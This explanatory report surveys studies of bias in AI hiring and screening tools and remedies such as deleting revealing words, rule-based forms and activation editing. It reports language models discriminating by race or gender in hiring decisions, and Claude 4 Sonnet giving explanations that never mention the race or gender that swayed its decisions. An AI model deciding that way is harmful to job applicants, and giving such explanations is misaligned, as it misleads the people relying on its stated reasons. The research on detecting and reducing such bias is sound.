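The growing use of AI-generated training data makes prediction harder still, since it could hide biases or compound them. There is some evidence that biases can build up when models use each other's outputs. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a picture and another draw a new picture from the description, then repeated the process. The people in the pictures tended to become younger, and in pictures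 of emotions they also tended to look more female. The researchers didn't retrain either model on the results, and doing so might have produced a different drift.

To forecast bias from small models, developers would also need to know how it changes with model size. In the Pythia experiment, the same pronoun swap had a bigger effect on larger models, so a developer who tested it only on the smallest would have underestimated its effect on the largest.

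## Résumé screening: removing clues to gender and race

An employer that screens job applications can try deleting the words that reveal a candidate's gender or race. This is simpler than changing the text that a language model learns from, which takes a lot of data and has effects that are hard to predict. Amazon tried a version of the deletion approach with an experimental recruiting tool.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

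Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job function or location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms that appeared on past candidates' résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications, most of them from men.

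By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not gender-neutral when it rated candidates for technical jobs. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had identified. Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. For example, a model could still rely on gendered words that few people would think to list, such as "executed".

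The company disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the bias and because the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random. The models would probably have failed even without the bias, so the tool is a poor test of whether editing out gendered terms can work.

The story also rests on one report, based on five anonymous sources. It gives no scores or error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the word "women's" lowered a candidate's rating or how much the edit helped. It is also unclear from the report exactly what outcome the models learned to predict. If they learned to predict who got hired, the labels may have been biased as well as the mix of applicants. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

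### Biographies without names or pronouns

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which stated the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They trained each type of model twice, once on all of the remaining text and once with first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" deleted.

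With the full text, the simplest model recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but a smaller share of those the model found:

share of women among surgeons found = (0.146 × 0.545) ÷ (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

A recruiter who used this model to look for surgeons would get a list with a smaller share of women than the data. The models tended to do worse on whichever sex was the minority in an occupation. The imbalance kept growing in a simulation where each round's candidates were the people the model had correctly identified in the previous round.

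Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. A separate model could still guess a person's sex correctly from the edited text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time. Chance would be 50%, because the researchers had balanced the sample so that occupation did not reveal sex. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the neural network relied more on "women" after the pronouns were deleted.

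The researchers found so many words correlated with gender that removing them all wasn't feasible. Some of these words may also describe the job itself, since men and women can specialise in different parts of the same occupation.

The clues also have to be deleted from the text the model reads once it is in use. A network trained on the edited text reacted strongly to "she" when the researchers put pronouns back. It used word representations learned from other web pages, and these already contained associations with "she".

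### What an anonymous résumé tells a language model

Employers increasingly use large language models to read résumés, and these models encode far more about what a hobby or volunteer job suggests about someone. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. Résumés for the same job differed only in the candidate's languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. The résumés that did best in the 18 models' hiring decisions tended to have details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

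When the researchers removed everything except the languages, one model could still identify ethnicity. An employer can delete the languages field, but other details can also reveal a candidate's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The models identified the candidate's background 75.7% of the time from sentences about community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model.

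Yet the clues hardly affected the models' decisions. Any common difference between the suitability scores of minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts was below 0.13 points out of 100. As with the X-ray networks that could detect race, a model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it.

Chen and Xiao also show how a test can make models look biased. When they made the models choose between two equally qualified candidates, most picks went to the résumé shown first, and one comparison seemed to show a group winning only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated the candidates as tied at least 94% of the time. The Singapore study allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain its results, but it used different models and résumés.

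### Changing only the name

A more direct test is to change one irrelevant detail and see whether the decision changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, wrote 3,000 pairs of short cases covering ten kinds of decision, including hiring, lending and medical treatment. They gave samples of these pairs to 11 language models and calculated the *flip rate*:

flip rate = pairs in which the decision changed ÷ all pairs

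| What changed | Example | Flip rate in hiring | Average over ten areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic details | "James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington" | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Authority | "MIT" becomes "State University" | 10.9% | 5.8% |
| Framing | "95% survived" becomes "5% died" | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Trivial edits, such as changed punctuation, flipped about 5% of decisions, so the demographic results are no higher than noise. GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never changed a decision because of a name, but each judged only about 100 such pairs, ten of them in hiring, so the true rate could still be 3% or 4%. The figure for authority in hiring comes from about 12 flips in 110 pairs. Some employers would also argue that a candidate's university is relevant, in which case not every flip is a fault.

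A flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the name on a résumé changes, doesn't show which group benefits. If 10 decisions in 100 change, the gap between the groups is 10 points when every change hurts Black candidates, but zero when half the changes help them and half hurt them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared identical résumés under different names and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models, and also depended on the prompt.

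### Letting fixed rules decide

Basu and Chakraborty tried to reduce flips by changing the decision procedure. In their *structured evaluation*, the language model fills in a form with facts from the case, and a short conventional program makes the decision by applying fixed rules to the form. In their lending example, good credit earns two points, stable employment and low debt earn one each, and the program approves anyone with at least two points. For hiring, the form has fields for years of experience, skills, education and fit with the role, but none for a name.

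The researchers compared the two procedures on nine models, counting all three kinds of flip in all ten areas. The median reduction was 49%.

| Model | Model decides | Rules decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

GPT-5.2 got worse, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. In hiring, there were no flips with structured evaluation. But in education, flips due to framing rose from 0.0% to 16.3%, and flips due to authority rose from 0.9% to 12.2%, although the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same models and cases. Forms seem to work best when the criteria are objective.

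A flip rate of zero also doesn't mean the rules are fair. A program that rejected everyone would have a flip rate of zero. So would one that deducted points only for career breaks, which are more common among women, because both versions of each case would include the same break.

### Instructions that stopped working

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works in simple tests but not in more realistic ones. They took real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to offer an interview. In the simple tests, the gaps between groups were close to zero with any of four anti-bias instructions.

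They then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

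Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Amazon's tool had the opposite bias, and the Singapore study found a preference for Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers suspected that references to diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they deleted those passages.

Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

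### Finding and neutralising a direction

As a language model reads a résumé, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponded to race and another that corresponded to gender. For each layer, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on short artificial cases in which names or other details indicated the person's group, and averaged the activations for each group.
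2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. They measured how far along u each group's average lies, and took the midpoint, b.
4. When the model read a new résumé, they moved every activation, v, to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

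Here v · u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which vary equally, and the averages were (6, 2) for men and (2, 2) for women. The groups differ only in the first number, so u is (1, 0) and b is 4. Activations of (5.5, 7) and (2.5, 7) both become (4, 7). The second number, which might reflect something like programming experience, doesn't change.

This edit requires no retraining, unlike the adversarial training of the X-ray networks, but it requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could test it only on four open models. Before the edit, the largest racial gap was 11 points with Meta's description and 7.6 in two other difficult tests. Afterwards, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

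In one of those tests, the researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either for a historically Black college, such as Howard, or for a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of this preference, even though the direction came from artificial cases that didn't involve these colleges.

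The table shows the effect on a general knowledge test and on the share of candidates that each model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | Knowledge test, before → after | Candidates accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

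Three models lost little general ability, and the smallest model lost 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this probably can't explain all of the changes. If two groups are the same size and their rates differ by 11 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one would raise the average by only 5.5 points, but Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5. An employer that edited its model this way would need to check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

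### What each remedy leaves open to proxies

The three remedies have different weaknesses. Suppose a candidate captained a women's football team and took three years off work to raise children.

An employer can delete revealing words such as "women's" from the résumé whichever model it uses. But someone has to think of every such word in advance, and they might miss the reference to children. Deleting the whole entry about the team would also remove evidence of leadership.

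Editing the activations doesn't require a list of words that suggest gender, because the edit moves the model's representation of gender to the midpoint whichever words suggest that the candidate is a woman. However, it removes only what lies along the direction the researchers found. A model that marks candidates down directly for career breaks would still do so, because it doesn't need to represent their gender to do that.

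Under fixed rules, the football team doesn't affect the score unless the form has an entry for it. But if the rules give points for years of experience, the candidate loses three years' worth for the break. The language model still fills in the form, and its biases can affect an entry such as "fit with the role". However, anyone can read the rules and argue about whether the break should count.

Proxies have also limited what Facebook achieved by removing demographic fields from its advertising tool. The hiring studies don't show which remedy is best, because they measured different things: gaps in recognising occupations, gaps in interview rates, and flipped decisions. None compared all three on the same résumés.

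### Evidence from hiring products in use

There appears to be no published evidence that redesigning a hiring product changed who got selected. The closest study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses candidates through online games instead of résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random players.

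Before releasing each model, pymetrics tested it against the US "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and retrained any model that failed. *Algorithm Audits* describes a 2020 review in which researchers at Northeastern University checked whether the company's code followed this process. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics funded the review, which covered seven models and found that the company had constrained their training in this way.

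Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the 0.8 threshold. But overall rates can hide differences between jobs. If one job accepts 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants, and another does the reverse, the overall rates can be equal. When Bommasani's team looked at each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates.

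One possible reason is that real applicants differed from the people in the company's tests. The study can't show whether the retraining helped, because it has no results for the same jobs without retraining. It also covers only recommendations, not hires, and most applicants didn't report their race.

Published audits may miss the same problem. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but Bommasani and colleagues report that the city's sample calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. Employers also have discretion in deciding whether the requirement applies to them.

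The strongest live experiment corrected a model's outputs without changing the model itself. In 2018, LinkedIn gave a random half of the users of its recruiting product search results that an extra program had reordered to be representative by gender. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) reports that 95% of these users' searches had representative results, compared with 33% for the other users. LinkedIn then extended the reordering to everyone. The company said this had not affected its business metrics, according to *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021). The experiment measured which candidates recruiters were shown, but did not measure whom they hired.

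Court records don't fill the gap either. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. A federal court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court has accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). It ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss in June 2026, but the law firm Duane Morris notes that the ruling wasn't a final decision on the merits.
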